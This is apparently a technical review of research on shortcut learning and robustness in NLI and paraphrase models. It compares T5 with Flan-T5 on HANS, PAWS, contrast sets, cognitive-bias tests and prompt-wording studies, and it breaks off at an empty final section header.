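Fine-tuning raised every score on ordinary test data and lowered every score on the challenge sets. On the overlap part of HANS, median accuracy reached 100% on examples where the overlap heuristic gives the right answer and fell below 10% on examples where it gives the wrong one. The model had evidently learned the heuristic from a small sample of ordinary data.

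The zero-shot model was poor at NLI, getting only about half of MNLI right. The scoring method may also have raised its score on conflicting examples, because adding the "neutral" and "contradiction" probabilities favours "non-entailment" when a model is unsure. But a model that always answered "non-entailment" would score 50% on HANS, so a score of 62.6% shows some ability to distinguish entailment from non-entailment.

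Training for longer did not restore accuracy on the conflicting examples. The researchers tried one to nine epochs with 512 examples per label, and accuracy fell at once and stayed low. Longer fine-tuning on all of MNLI, however, helped RoBERTa a great deal. The number of exceptions to the overlap rule could explain the difference. At the rate that McCoy and colleagues found in MNLI, a random sample of 1,536 examples (512 for each of three labels) would contain about one exception, so repeating the sample would give the model almost no evidence that the rule fails.

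The remedy that Utama and colleagues propose is a penalty for moving the weights far from their pretrained values:

loss = α × task loss + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As α rises during training, the emphasis shifts from the penalty to the task. This method recovered about two thirds of the loss on HANS and about a third of the loss on PAWS and the Scramble Test, and lowered scores on the ordinary tests by at most 1.6 points. Freezing the lowest 18 layers did slightly better on HANS (61.6%) but reduced MNLI accuracy to 76.5%.

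It's unclear how much of this applies to T5. The original checkpoints were trained on MNLI and QQP, so they can't be tested zero-shot on either, and T5 1.1 often fails to produce a valid label without further training. The closest evidence comes from Ross and colleagues, who report that T5-Large scored 51.5% on HANS after training on 1,000 examples. That is about as low as RoBERTa's score after fine-tuning, but without a score from before training, we can't tell whether fine-tuning caused it.

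Prompting a model without changing its weights doesn't guarantee good results either. Gupta and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, a decoder-only model, eight solved examples in a prompt, and it scored 56.2% on HANS and 57.2% on PAWS-QQP. The PAWS-QQP score beats the best fine-tuned model's 50.9% but is worse than always answering "not a paraphrase". *StarFT* (2025) still describes how to keep a zero-shot model's robustness during fine-tuning as an open question, and proposes another kind of penalty.

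### Data and size compared

The results for T5-Base and T5-11B allow a rough comparison of using better data with using a model about 50 times as large. The T5-Base scores come from Liu and colleagues and the T5-11B scores from Gupta and colleagues, and the two groups trained their models differently. For T5-11B on older data, the table uses the best scores from any accurate model, so T5-11B's own scores can't be higher. The ANLI figures for T5-11B are averages over the three rounds.

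| Model | HANS, older data | HANS, WANLI | ANLI, older data | ANLI, WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 76.4% | 86.3% | 30.6% | 38.2% |
| T5-11B | at most 80.1% | 92.0% | at most about 56% | about 60% |

Training data matters more than size on HANS, but size matters more on ANLI. On HANS, switching to WANLI adds about 10 points for T5-Base and at least 12 for T5-11B, whereas moving from T5-Base to T5-11B adds at most 4 points with older training data and 6 with WANLI. T5-Base trained on WANLI also beats T5-11B trained on SNLI or MNLI. On ANLI, the larger model scores about 22 points higher when both are trained on WANLI, while switching to WANLI adds only about 8 points for T5-Base. Since ANLI doesn't target a particular cue, a larger T5 seems to get better at NLI in general while still relying on the shortcuts that HANS tests.

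The penalty also raised scores more than increasing model size did, though only in RoBERTa. Utama and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, which has nearly three times as many parameters, on the same number of examples. RoBERTa-large scored 4.9 points higher than RoBERTa-base on HANS, 2.7 on PAWS and 1.6 on the Scramble Test. Adding the penalty to RoBERTa-large raised its scores by a further 5.4, 7.5 and 5.3 points.

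The evidence that better data helps T5 comes from NLI. WANLI contains no paraphrase labels, so it can't be used to test whether better data would fix T5-11B's low score on PAWS-QQP, a paraphrase benchmark.

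## Is Flan-T5 less dependent on shortcuts than T5?

No published experiment seems to have fine-tuned T5 and Flan-T5 in the same way and compared them on HANS, so the question is still open. Existing comparisons of the two models measure ordinary accuracy or human-like biases in reasoning and decision-making. The closest evidence on shortcuts comes from Flan-T5 alone, which still makes many mistakes when a small edit to a question changes the right answer.

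### What a fair test needs

A fair test would meet four conditions:

1. The two models are the same size.
2. The comparison model is T5-LM, the base checkpoint from which Flan-T5 starts. The original T5 and T5 1.1 differ from Flan-T5 in other ways as well.
3. Both models get the same fine-tuning, with several random seeds for each.
4. Neither model has trained on the challenge set or on examples made in the same way.

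Flan-T5 learns new tasks faster than T5-LM, which makes it hard to give both models equivalent fine-tuning. Flan-T5 may be further along after the same number of steps, and longer training can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut, as it did for RoBERTa on HANS. Researchers would therefore need to compare the models at several points in training and check that both have learned the ordinary task.

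Prompting the two models without fine-tuning them would be simpler but unfair to T5-LM. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that base models tended to answer a question with more questions. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports that T5-11B scored 23.0% on the MMLU exams, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Flan-T5 of the same size scored 55%.

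If the base model guessed on HANS, its heuristic gap would be near zero, and if it always answered "entailment", the gap would be 100 points. Neither result would show how much the model relies on word overlap.

The same design would work for T5Gemma, Google's newer encoder-decoder family. Its first models, from 2025, come in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions that share the same pretraining. Google did not use the Flan recipe for them, so a result would apply to instruction tuning more generally and only indirectly to Flan-T5.

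### NLI and paraphrase data in Flan-T5's training

Flan-T5 was trained on several tasks that researchers use to study shortcuts. Its training data includes Flan 2021, a collection that *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) introduced. A list of the collection's 70 tasks, posted by a user on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, includes MNLI, SNLI, all three rounds of ANLI, QQP and the Wikipedia part of PAWS. HANS is not on the list, but the list doesn't cover P3 and Super-Natural Instructions, the other large collections in Flan-T5's training data, so HANS could still be in the training data.

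| Dataset | In Flan-T5's training data? | Possible effect on a shortcut test |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI and SNLI | Yes | Teaches the task, along with the cues that go with its labels |
| QQP | Yes | Teaches that pairs with the same words are usually paraphrases |
| PAWS (Wikipedia part) | Yes | Teaches that pairs with the same words may not be paraphrases |
| ANLI | Yes | Makes ANLI a test of a familiar dataset |
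| HANS | Not in the Flan 2021 part | Probably still usable as a test |
| WANLI | No | Allows fine-tuning on data that is new to both models |

Task exposure can make a model look more robust than it is. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI plus examples of all 30 HANS templates. BERT then did much better on HANS, but they warned that it might just have memorised the templates. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) reports that the benefit carried over to a different word-overlap test only on examples about as long as those in HANS.

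This is a particular problem for testing Flan-T5 on PAWS-QQP. Both parts of PAWS contain sentences that a program made by swapping words, and Flan-T5 has already trained on many of them in the Wikipedia part. If it did much better than T5-11B on PAWS-QQP, that training would be the most likely reason. Flan-T5 might have learned to pay more attention to word order in general, or only to handle swapped sentences like those in PAWS. Telling which would require a test with a different kind of sentence.

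Unlike T5-LM, Flan-T5 trained on MNLI during instruction tuning, which could also give it shortcuts that T5-LM lacks. Most of the high-overlap examples in MNLI support the overlap rule, so Flan-T5 could start fine-tuning with the rule partly learned.

The inverted tasks might strengthen this effect. Another dataset page on Hugging Face lists inverted versions of MNLI, SNLI and ANLI among the Flan tasks. In these, the model might receive a premise and the label "entailment" and have to write the hypothesis. Crowd workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, so learning to imitate them could lead the model to associate shared words with entailment more strongly. Testing this conjecture would require training a version of Flan-T5 without the inverted tasks.

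A third model, T5-LM trained on the same tasks as Flan-T5 but without the instructions, would help to separate the effect of instructions from that of the data. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* reports an experiment of this kind on general ability, using a decoder-only model with 137 billion parameters. On NLI datasets held out of training, the model scored 56.2% after training with instructions and 50.5% after training on bare inputs and outputs, so part of the benefit came from the instructions themselves.

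The same paper has a rare result on misleading word overlap from a model that was not instruction-tuned on any paraphrase tasks. The model was tested with solved examples in the prompt, and its accuracy on the Wikipedia part of PAWS was 66.2%, compared with 53.5% for the base model. Instruction tuning can evidently help with sentences that share most of their words, even without training on paraphrases. But accuracy on QQP, an ordinary paraphrase dataset, rose slightly more, from 58.9% to 73.5%, so this looks more like a general improvement at recognising paraphrases than a specific reduction in shortcut reliance. The two models also had different numbers of examples in their prompts, and both scored far below the 91.9% that a fine-tuned T5-11B reached on PAWS.

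### Fine-tuning both models on the same data

Longpre and colleagues came close to a fair test by fine-tuning T5 and Flan-T5 with the same settings for up to 100,000 steps on each of several tasks. Two of the tasks, WANLI and MedNLI (which uses clinical notes), were NLI datasets outside the Flan collection. Flan-T5 scored higher and needed fewer steps. On some tasks with little training data, it beat the fine-tuned T5 without being fine-tuned on them.

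These results are a good reason to start from Flan-T5 when building a model for one task. They are not evidence about shortcuts, because Longpre and colleagues scored each model on test data from the same source as its training data, where a shortcut still works. A model that has learned the overlap rule from MNLI might even learn another NLI dataset faster because of it. Testing the two WANLI-trained models on HANS would have met most of the conditions for a fair comparison. Since training on WANLI improves T5-Base's HANS score, the test would also show whether instruction tuning brings any improvement beyond that from better data.

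Kanakarajan and Sankarasubbu (2023), in *Saama AI Research at SemEval-2023 Task 7*, matched the two models more explicitly. They fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter versions of T5-LM and Flan-T5 on the same 1,770 examples from an NLI task about breast cancer trials. In each example, the premise comes from one or two trial reports and the hypothesis is an expert's statement, such as a claim about who was eligible. The task is to decide whether the reports support or contradict the statement.

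| Model | F1 on the test set |
|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL, no fine-tuning | 0.727 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, fine-tuned | 0.834 |
| T5-LM-XXL, fine-tuned | 0.437 |

The difference between the fine-tuned models is very large, but it probably reflects how little T5-LM had learned. If the two labels are equally common in the test set, as they are in the development set, random guessing would get an F1 of about 0.5. The researchers trained Flan-T5 at a very low learning rate for two epochs in batches of eight, which is only about 440 weight updates. That was enough for Flan-T5, which could already do NLI, but apparently too little for T5-LM, which had to learn what the task was.

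Comparing the two models on HANS would have shown almost nothing about shortcuts, even though they had the same size, parent and training data. T5-LM couldn't do the task, which makes a heuristic gap hard to interpret. It would first need to be trained longer, or with a higher learning rate, until its ordinary accuracy was close to Flan-T5's.

Kanakarajan and Sankarasubbu also ran into the scoring problem that affects T5 models on HANS. Before fine-tuning, Flan-T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters sometimes answered "Yes" or "No" when the prompt asked for "Entailment" or "Contradiction", so the researchers converted these answers to the right labels. A program that counted every unexpected answer as "non-entailment" would have scored each "Yes" as its opposite. Even an instruction-tuned model may therefore need careful scoring when tested with prompts alone.

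### Flan-T5 on contrast sets

Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B on contrast sets from eight of Gardner and colleagues' ten datasets. They left out one that uses images and one on grammatical analysis, for which prompting did not give reasonable results. They added CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negation. Each prompt had an instruction and eight solved examples.

On every dataset, Flan-T5's consistency, the share of groups it got entirely right, was well below its score on the original items. Some of that gap would appear even without shortcuts, because the model has to get every item in a group right. A model that is right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 61% of three-item groups entirely right. The results show that Flan-T5 often fails to adjust its answer to a small edit, but not how many of those failures come from a surface cue.

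Flan-T5 had an advantage on these tests because its instruction data included the training sets for every dataset except CondaQA. Its consistency was still low on every dataset except IMDb, the film review dataset. Training on a task evidently doesn't ensure that a model handles small changes to it.

Gupta and colleagues wrote explanations for the solved examples so that Flan-T5 would produce a chain of thought before answering, but this did not raise consistency on any dataset. Sampling several chains of thought and taking the most common answer helped on only two datasets, both about time: MC-TACO, which covers things like how long events last, and MATRES, which covers the order in which they happen.

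On IMDb, MC-TACO, Quoref and ROPES, Flan-T5 was much more consistent than the models that Gardner and colleagues tested in 2020. On BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and DROP (questions that often need arithmetic), it had higher ordinary scores than the older models, but without a matching improvement in consistency. Instruction tuning may have contributed to the gains, but Flan-T5 is also far larger than most of the older models, and Gupta and colleagues did not test T5-LM.

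The decoder-only models Llama 2 and Tülu 2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, were both less consistent than Flan-T5 on average. This could be because Flan-T5 was trained on nearly all of these datasets.

### Human-like biases in T5 and Flan-T5

The nearest matched comparisons are about cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement. In their 2023 study, Itzhak and colleagues tested the 11-billion-parameter versions of T5 and Flan-T5 for three of them:

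- **The decoy effect.** A shopper chooses between a cheap phone and a better but more expensive one. Adding a third phone that is worse than the expensive one in every respect should make no difference, but it makes people more likely to choose the expensive one. A decoy can also favour the cheap phone.
- **The certainty effect.** Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average.
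- **Belief bias.** People tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion. "All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent things. Therefore some diamonds are transparent things" is invalid, but the conclusion is true, so it is easy to accept.

Each test has a treatment version, which includes the element that causes the bias, and a control version without it. For belief bias, the control uses invented words, such as "All zint are thade". One option in each question is the target, and the score is

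bias score = share of target answers in the treatment − share of target answers in the control

A score of 1 means the strongest possible human-like bias, 0 means no bias, and a negative score means a bias in the opposite direction.

| Bias | T5 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy that favours the expensive option | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Decoy that favours the cheap option | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| Certainty effect | 0.09 | 0.17 |
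| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Flan-T5 has the higher score in four of the five rows, though the difference in the certainty effect is not statistically significant. Its score in the first row is negative because it already chose the more expensive product almost every time without a decoy, which left little room for a decoy to make that choice more common.

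Belief bias is the most similar to a shortcut because each argument has a right answer, which is the target. In the treatment arguments for these two scores, belief and logic agree. A score of 0.50 therefore means that Flan-T5's accuracy on valid arguments was 50 percentage points higher when the conclusion was believable than when the words were invented. The heuristic gap is similar, but it compares aligned examples with conflicting ones instead of neutral ones.

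T5's near-zero bias scores are weak evidence that it reasons without bias. A model that guesses also scores about zero, since its accuracy is the same with real and invented words. When Itzhak and colleagues added examples of the answer format to the prompt, the base models' scores stayed low, except for Mistral's. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, but T5 may still have been unable to follow the logic. In the GPT-3 family, the models that were more accurate on these arguments also had higher bias scores.

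The comparison isn't perfectly matched either, because the base model was T5 1.1, which differs from Flan-T5 in LM adaptation as well as instruction tuning. The researchers also scored the two models differently. They read Flan-T5's answer from its generated text, but for T5 they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, correcting for answers that are likely in any context. In a small trial, applying this correction to instruction-tuned models made little difference.

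Size had no consistent effect on Flan-T5. The 11-billion-parameter version had higher scores than the 3-billion-parameter one for the cheap decoy, the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments, and lower scores for the other two. The paper attributes the lower score on invalid arguments to better accuracy on the neutral arguments in one place and to worse accuracy in another. Only the first explanation fits the definition of the score, because better accuracy on the neutral arguments raises the share that is subtracted.

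None of these biases is a shortcut in the sense of a cue that predicts the label in a training set. The decoy and certainty questions have no correct label, so accuracy can't fall when a correlation breaks. Belief bias does cause errors, but the cue is general knowledge about diamonds and gems, whereas the overlap heuristic depends on how two sentences are worded. A model could have a strong belief bias and handle "The doctors visited the lawyer" correctly, or have a weak one and get it wrong. Still, the 2023 results show that instruction tuning can make a model more sensitive to something it should ignore, even as its general ability improves.

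### Swapping the instruction data

In the later study, Itzhak and colleagues tested whether such biases come from pretraining or from the instruction data. They trained two pretrained models, T5-11B and the decoder-only OLMo-7B, on each of two instruction datasets. One was a sample of 350,000 examples from the Flan collection, and the other was Tülu 2, which contains conversations with an assistant. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 12 models, and measured 32 biases in each model. To reduce computation, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

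Models trained on the same instruction data should have similar scores if the biases came from that data, while models built from the same pretrained model should have similar scores if the biases came from pretraining. The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured how well the points grouped by instruction data and by pretrained model. They included the original instruction-tuned models. One measure was the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones.

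| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping by pretrained model works better, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. But these groups still overlap heavily. Models built from different pretrained models are only about 12% further apart than models built from the same one, so much of the variation has some other cause. Random seeds account for part of it. In three runs of T5-11B on the Flan sample, the scores for in-group bias (favouring members of one's own group) were −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67.

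The scores for belief bias on valid arguments show an effect of instruction tuning that is not visible in the grouped results. The last two columns are averages over three seeds.

| Pretrained model | Before tuning | Original instruction-tuned version | Flan sample | Tülu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.20 |

Itzhak and colleagues point out that the direction of the bias depends on the pretrained model. T5's score is positive and OLMo's is negative, whichever instruction data they were trained on. But the size of T5's bias depends heavily on how it was tuned. Training on the Flan sample raised T5-11B's MMLU score from 23% to 51%, most of the way to Flan-T5's 55%, but produced only about a quarter of Flan-T5's increase in belief bias. The original Flan-T5 trained on far more examples and updated all of its weights, and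 the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

A cheaper copy of Flan-T5 can therefore match most of its general ability without matching its biases. Such a copy could also differ from Flan-T5 in how much it relies on shortcuts, so a test of how instruction tuning affects T5 would need to use the original Flan-T5 or show that a substitute behaves like it on the challenge set.

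In this experiment, the effect of "pretraining" also includes any effect of architecture and size, because T5 and OLMo differ in both as well as in their pretraining text. The researchers found the same pattern in six public models based on Llama 2 and Mistral. Both parent models are decoder-only and have about 7 billion parameters, so architecture and size can't fully explain the pattern.

The finding may not extend to the overlap heuristic. Biases such as the certainty effect could come from human-written pretraining text, but the link between shared words and the label "entailment" comes from labelled datasets such as MNLI, which Flan-T5 was trained on but T5-LM was not. Instruction data could therefore affect this shortcut more than it affects most of the 32 biases.

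## Does instruction tuning teach shortcuts of its own?

Instruction data can pass on the shortcuts in datasets like MNLI, and the instructions also have regularities. Someone who writes ten templates for an NLI task will probably use the word "hypothesis" in several of them and offer the same few answers each time. A model can learn which answers go with which words and do well on the training tasks without working out what the instruction means.

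Learning these regularities could also raise scores on new tasks. A base checkpoint often produces text that scoring programs reject, so a model that has only learned to pick one of the listed options will score higher, even if it picks at random. The input can also reveal the task, since two sentences and a yes-or-no question usually indicate NLI.

A better test for shortcuts is to give the model an instruction whose meaning calls for one answer while a familiar cue points to another. A lower score after rewording an instruction isn't enough to show a shortcut, because the new wording may be harder to follow. The contrast sets on which Flan-T5 was inconsistent test something different, because their edits change the question rather than the instruction.

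### Tuning on stripped instructions

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) removed most of the meaning from the instructions before tuning. They tuned LM-adapted T5-Large, the base checkpoint of Flan-T5-Large, on 756 tasks from Super-Natural Instructions and tested it on 119 others. Each task has a definition, which explains what to do, and some solved examples. They cut the definitions of classification tasks down to a list of labels, such as "Label: Yes. Label: No.", and deleted the definitions of tasks with open-ended answers.

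Models tuned and tested with these stripped definitions did almost as well as models with the full ones, whether they had 10 training examples per task or 800. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the definition but put a wrongly solved example in each training prompt. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task. With 200, the models that had seen correct examples did slightly better.

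Much of the benefit of light tuning seems to come from learning the answer format. Before tuning, T5-Large gave a valid label on 27% of classification items and the right label on 12.8%. Tuning on one example per task raised these figures to 97% and 43%, but 43% is about the accuracy of choosing a valid label at random (42.6%). With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so further tuning teaches the model more than the format.

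The results with stripped definitions are weaker evidence than they look. Those prompts still had two correctly solved examples, which may have been enough to identify the task, and the prompts with a wrong example still had the full definition. Kung and Peng therefore show that a model can do without either source of information when it has the other, but not that it ignores both.

One of their tasks shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model is relying on a cue or following an instruction. The model has to label what a number in a text refers to, such as a year or an age. If the number refers to something mentioned nearby, the label is "REFERENCE". The task definition uses the word "reference" eight times. The model with full definitions answered "REFERENCE" 55% of the time, compared with 4% for the model with stripped definitions. Kung and Peng suspect that the repetition caused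 the difference. But the definition also includes an instruction to prefer "REFERENCE" when two labels fit, and the model may have been following it.

Definitions can matter more to a model with different training. Alpaca is a decoder-only model with 7 billion parameters, tuned on a wide range of user requests. Without further tuning, its score on open-ended tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when the researchers removed the definitions.

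### Misleading instructions

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) gave models NLI pairs with instructions for the wrong task. Most of the pairs came from RTE, a small NLI dataset, and "yes" always counted as entailment.

| Type of template | What it adds to the two sentences |
|---|---|
| Instructive | A question about whether the premise justifies the hypothesis |
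| Moderately misleading | A question about whether one sentence paraphrases the other, or whether they have many similar words |
| Extremely misleading | A question about whether the premise is sports news |
| Irrelevant | A remark about cooking with bonito flakes |
| Empty | Nothing |

The models included LM-adapted T5 and T0, which Victor Sanh and colleagues made in 2021 by instruction-tuning LM-adapted T5 on dozens of datasets. They left out all NLI data, so T0, unlike Flan-T5, was not trained on the task tested here. A larger version, T0++, has 11 billion parameters and was trained on more tasks, but still not on NLI.

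Without any labelled examples, T0++ got 78% of RTE right both when prompted to judge whether the hypothesis was justified and when prompted with "Is that grammatically correct?" Every sentence in RTE is grammatical, so a model that followed the second instruction would always answer "yes" and score 52.7%.

On average, T0++ still did better with instructive templates than with any other type. For the 3-billion-parameter T0, instructive templates had a clear advantage only over empty ones. The 11-billion-parameter T0 was in between, doing no better with instructive templates than with moderately misleading ones. Size and more varied tuning both seem to make a model more sensitive to an instruction's meaning. The T5 base models scored only slightly above chance, so this test can't show whether tuning made them more or less sensitive.

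Webson and Pavlick trained the models on a few labelled examples to get useful scores from the base models. The table shows whether the 11-billion-parameter models, after training on 16 examples, did significantly better with instructive templates than with each of the other types.

| Model | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-adapted T5 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
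| T0 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| T0++ | Yes | No | No | Yes |

By this count, the instruction-tuned models were slightly less sensitive to the meaning of the prompt than their base checkpoint. But this isn't good evidence of a shortcut, because the training labels were always NLI labels, so a model that learned to ignore a misleading question was learning the right thing. The researchers found the same general pattern on HANS.

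The answer words mattered more than the templates. T0 with 3 billion parameters learned faster from the question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper NLI question with "cat" and "dog" as answers. People can pick up an arbitrary mapping like this in a few trials.

### What people do with the same prompts

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do worse at NLI with misleading or irrelevant instructions, but they were wrong about irrelevant ones, according to *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023). The study tested crowd workers and used only the first item each person saw. When an irrelevant remark about Middle English was placed between the two sentences, 79% of people's answers were correct for NLI, compared with 83% for both T0++ and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. If a model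 does NLI when the prompt specifies no task, that is therefore weak evidence that it misunderstands prompts.

People did, however, follow misleading instructions. The researchers tested this with pairs for which the instructed task and NLI had opposite answers. In one item, the passage says that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, and the second sentence says that the female is called a buck. If the instruction asks whether the two share many words, the answer is "yes", but the NLI answer is "no".

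People usually gave the answer to the question in the prompt. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to give the NLI answer instead. GPT-4 answered more like people, though its results varied a lot between templates.

Of the tests of Flan-T5's response to instructions, this one comes closest to showing a shortcut, because the form of the input suggests one task while the instruction specifies another. When the template asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, Flan-T5 gave the NLI answer on only three of five items (60%), and T0++ gave it on all five. Training on NLI may explain Flan-T5's preference for that task, but it can't explain T0++'s. A model may also give the NLI answer by chance if it can't do the other task. The experiment didn't include a base checkpoint, so it doesn't show whether instruction tuning created this preference.

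### Damaged instructions

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, tuned the 3- and 11-billion-parameter T5 models on Super-Natural Instructions and then tested them on new tasks with damaged instructions. The table shows accuracy on the NLI tasks, with and without two solved examples in the prompt. They tested the larger model only with examples.

| Instruction | T5-3B, no examples | T5-3B, examples | T5-11B, examples |
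|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.1% | 46.6% | 64.5% |
| Without common words such as "the" | 31.6% | 44.5% | 61.8% |
| Words in random order | 8.6% | 41.5% | 56.1% |
| Instruction for another task | 1.2% | 28.3% | 48.3% |

The score of 1.2% is strong evidence that tuned models do not ignore the instruction. If T5-3B had recognised NLI from the two sentences alone, an instruction for another task would have made little difference. The score is so far below chance that the model must have stopped giving NLI labels, probably because it switched to the other task's answer format. Webson and Pavlick's misleading questions all called for "yes" or "no", so they left the format unchanged. Together, the two studies suggest that an instruction affects the form of the answer more than it affects which question the model answers.

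Examples in a prompt can introduce shortcuts, but here they made up for much of the performance lost to a wrong instruction. Gu and colleagues conclude that correct examples with a wrong instruction mostly work better than a correct instruction alone. For T5-3B, this held in only three of the six task categories scored by exact match, and NLI was not one of them (28.3% against 40.1%).

Rewording the instructions hurt performance much less than damaging them did. Three graduate students wrote new instructions for 23 of the test tasks, and the researchers again included solved examples in the prompts. On the NLI tasks, T5-11B's average fell from 67.0% with the original instructions to 65.0% with the new ones, while T5-3B improved. These results show some sensitivity to wording but no particular shortcut.

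### Flan-T5 and unfamiliar wording

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested all five sizes of Flan-T5 without giving it solved examples. They compared instructions from Flan-T5's training data with new ones written by 36 graduate students who work on language technology. They used the MMLU exams and 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a large and varied collection. The BIG-bench figures below are simple averages across the 14 tasks.

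| Flan-T5 size | MMLU, familiar → new wording | BIG-bench, familiar → new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 29.4% → 29.6% | 34.2% → 37.0% |
| Base | 34.1% → 33.8% | 44.0% → 43.1% |
| Large | 41.1% → 40.7% | 53.4% → 48.7% |
| XL | 48.1% → 47.5% | 60.7% → 57.0% |
| XXL | 53.2% → 52.7% | 64.7% → 61.9% |

With new wording, the three larger models score about 3 to 5 points lower on BIG-bench and almost the same on MMLU. (The paper's introduction reports an average drop of 6.9 points for Flan-T5-XXL, but its main results report 2.2.) The smallest models lose little or nothing, probably because they are already close to guessing on many of the tasks. Over half of Flan-T5-Large's drop comes from a single fact-checking task, on which accuracy fell from 72.6% to 36.4%. The results therefore don't clearly show whether larger models are more or less sensitive to wording.

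These drops are evidence that the models are sensitive to wording, not that they rely on a shortcut. The familiar instructions were general enough for any multiple-choice or classification task, whereas the students wrote theirs for particular BIG-bench tasks, so the two sets differed in more than familiarity. Some of the new instructions may also have been unclear. On a task about describing code, Flan-T5-XXL averaged 72.9% with the students' instructions, with a standard deviation of 22 points between them. On another task, about the behaviour of characters in stories, it did better with the new instructions than with the familiar ones (77.4% against 71.0%).

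A smaller experiment is more informative about shortcuts. Sun and colleagues gave Flan-T5-XXL six kinds of instruction on seven BIG-bench tasks.

| Instruction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar, from the most similar training task | 60.5% |
| Familiar, from an unrelated task with the same answer format | 57.4% |
| New, from the students | 56.8% |
| New, from the task's author | 56.4% |
| Nonsense | 39.3% |
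| Familiar and similar, but negated | 30.0% |

Wrong but familiar instructions beat right but unfamiliar ones by only 0.6 points, well within the variation between instructions, though the researchers emphasise this result. The 18-point difference between the wrong familiar instructions and nonsense is more convincing. It suggests that most of an instruction's benefit comes from setting the answer format, as it did for T5-Large in Kung and Peng's experiments.

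However, negating the instructions, so that they told the model not to do the task, halved accuracy, to well below the score for nonsense instructions. Negation would have had little effect on a model that looked only for familiar words, so Flan-T5-XXL must take some account of what the instruction means.

Sun and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by freezing Flan-T5-XL and training a short prefix that encouraged it to give similar outputs for an instruction and its paraphrases. This raised the model's BIG-bench score with new wording from 51.9% to 53.7% and left its score with familiar wording almost unchanged. Updating all of the model's weights on the paraphrases lowered both scores by several points.

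### Words from the Flan templates

If Flan-T5 associates particular words with particular tasks, adding one of those words to an instruction should worsen its output even when the meaning stays the same. *Superfluous Instruction* (Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) tests this by adding phrases such as "without generating unrelated text" to ordinary instructions. It replaces "text" with words that appear often in the Flan templates but mostly in a few tasks, such as "hypotheses" and "summaries", and it also varies the word "unrelated". As a control, it uses words with a weaker link to particular tasks, such as "opinions".

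They tested Flan-T5-XL, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, a related model with 20 billion parameters, on MMLU and on BBH, a set of 23 difficult BIG-bench tasks. The table shows how many points each model lost relative to its score with the ordinary instruction.

| Model | MMLU, template words | MMLU, control words | BBH, template words | BBH, control words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
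| Flan-T5-XXL | 5.6 | 4.9 | 10.4 | 6.9 |
| Flan-UL2 | 16.1 | 4.4 | 17.8 | 9.4 |

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the models overfit to words in the templates. This is convincing for Flan-UL2, which lost far more with the template words than with the control words. For the two Flan-T5 models, most of the loss also occurs with the control words, so the awkward extra phrase seems to be the main problem. But the control may understate the effect of template words, because it included "definitions", which is rare in the original Flan templates but common in the newer version. That word lowered Flan-UL2's BBH score by 19.4 points.

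The clearest sign of a word-based shortcut in Flan-T5 comes from a BBH task in which the model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether a sentence about sports is plausible. With the ordinary instruction, Flan-T5-XXL often answered with an option number, such as "(II)", although there were no numbered options. Suzuki and colleagues point out that "plausible" also appears in the Flan templates for COPA, a multiple-choice task, so the model may have learned to respond to the word with an option number. This would be a shortcut in the full sense, because the cue leads to a predictable wrong answer. Flan-T5-XXL did better when the superfluous phrase was present, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not test it by replacing "plausible" with another word.

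### Sentence patterns in OLMo-2

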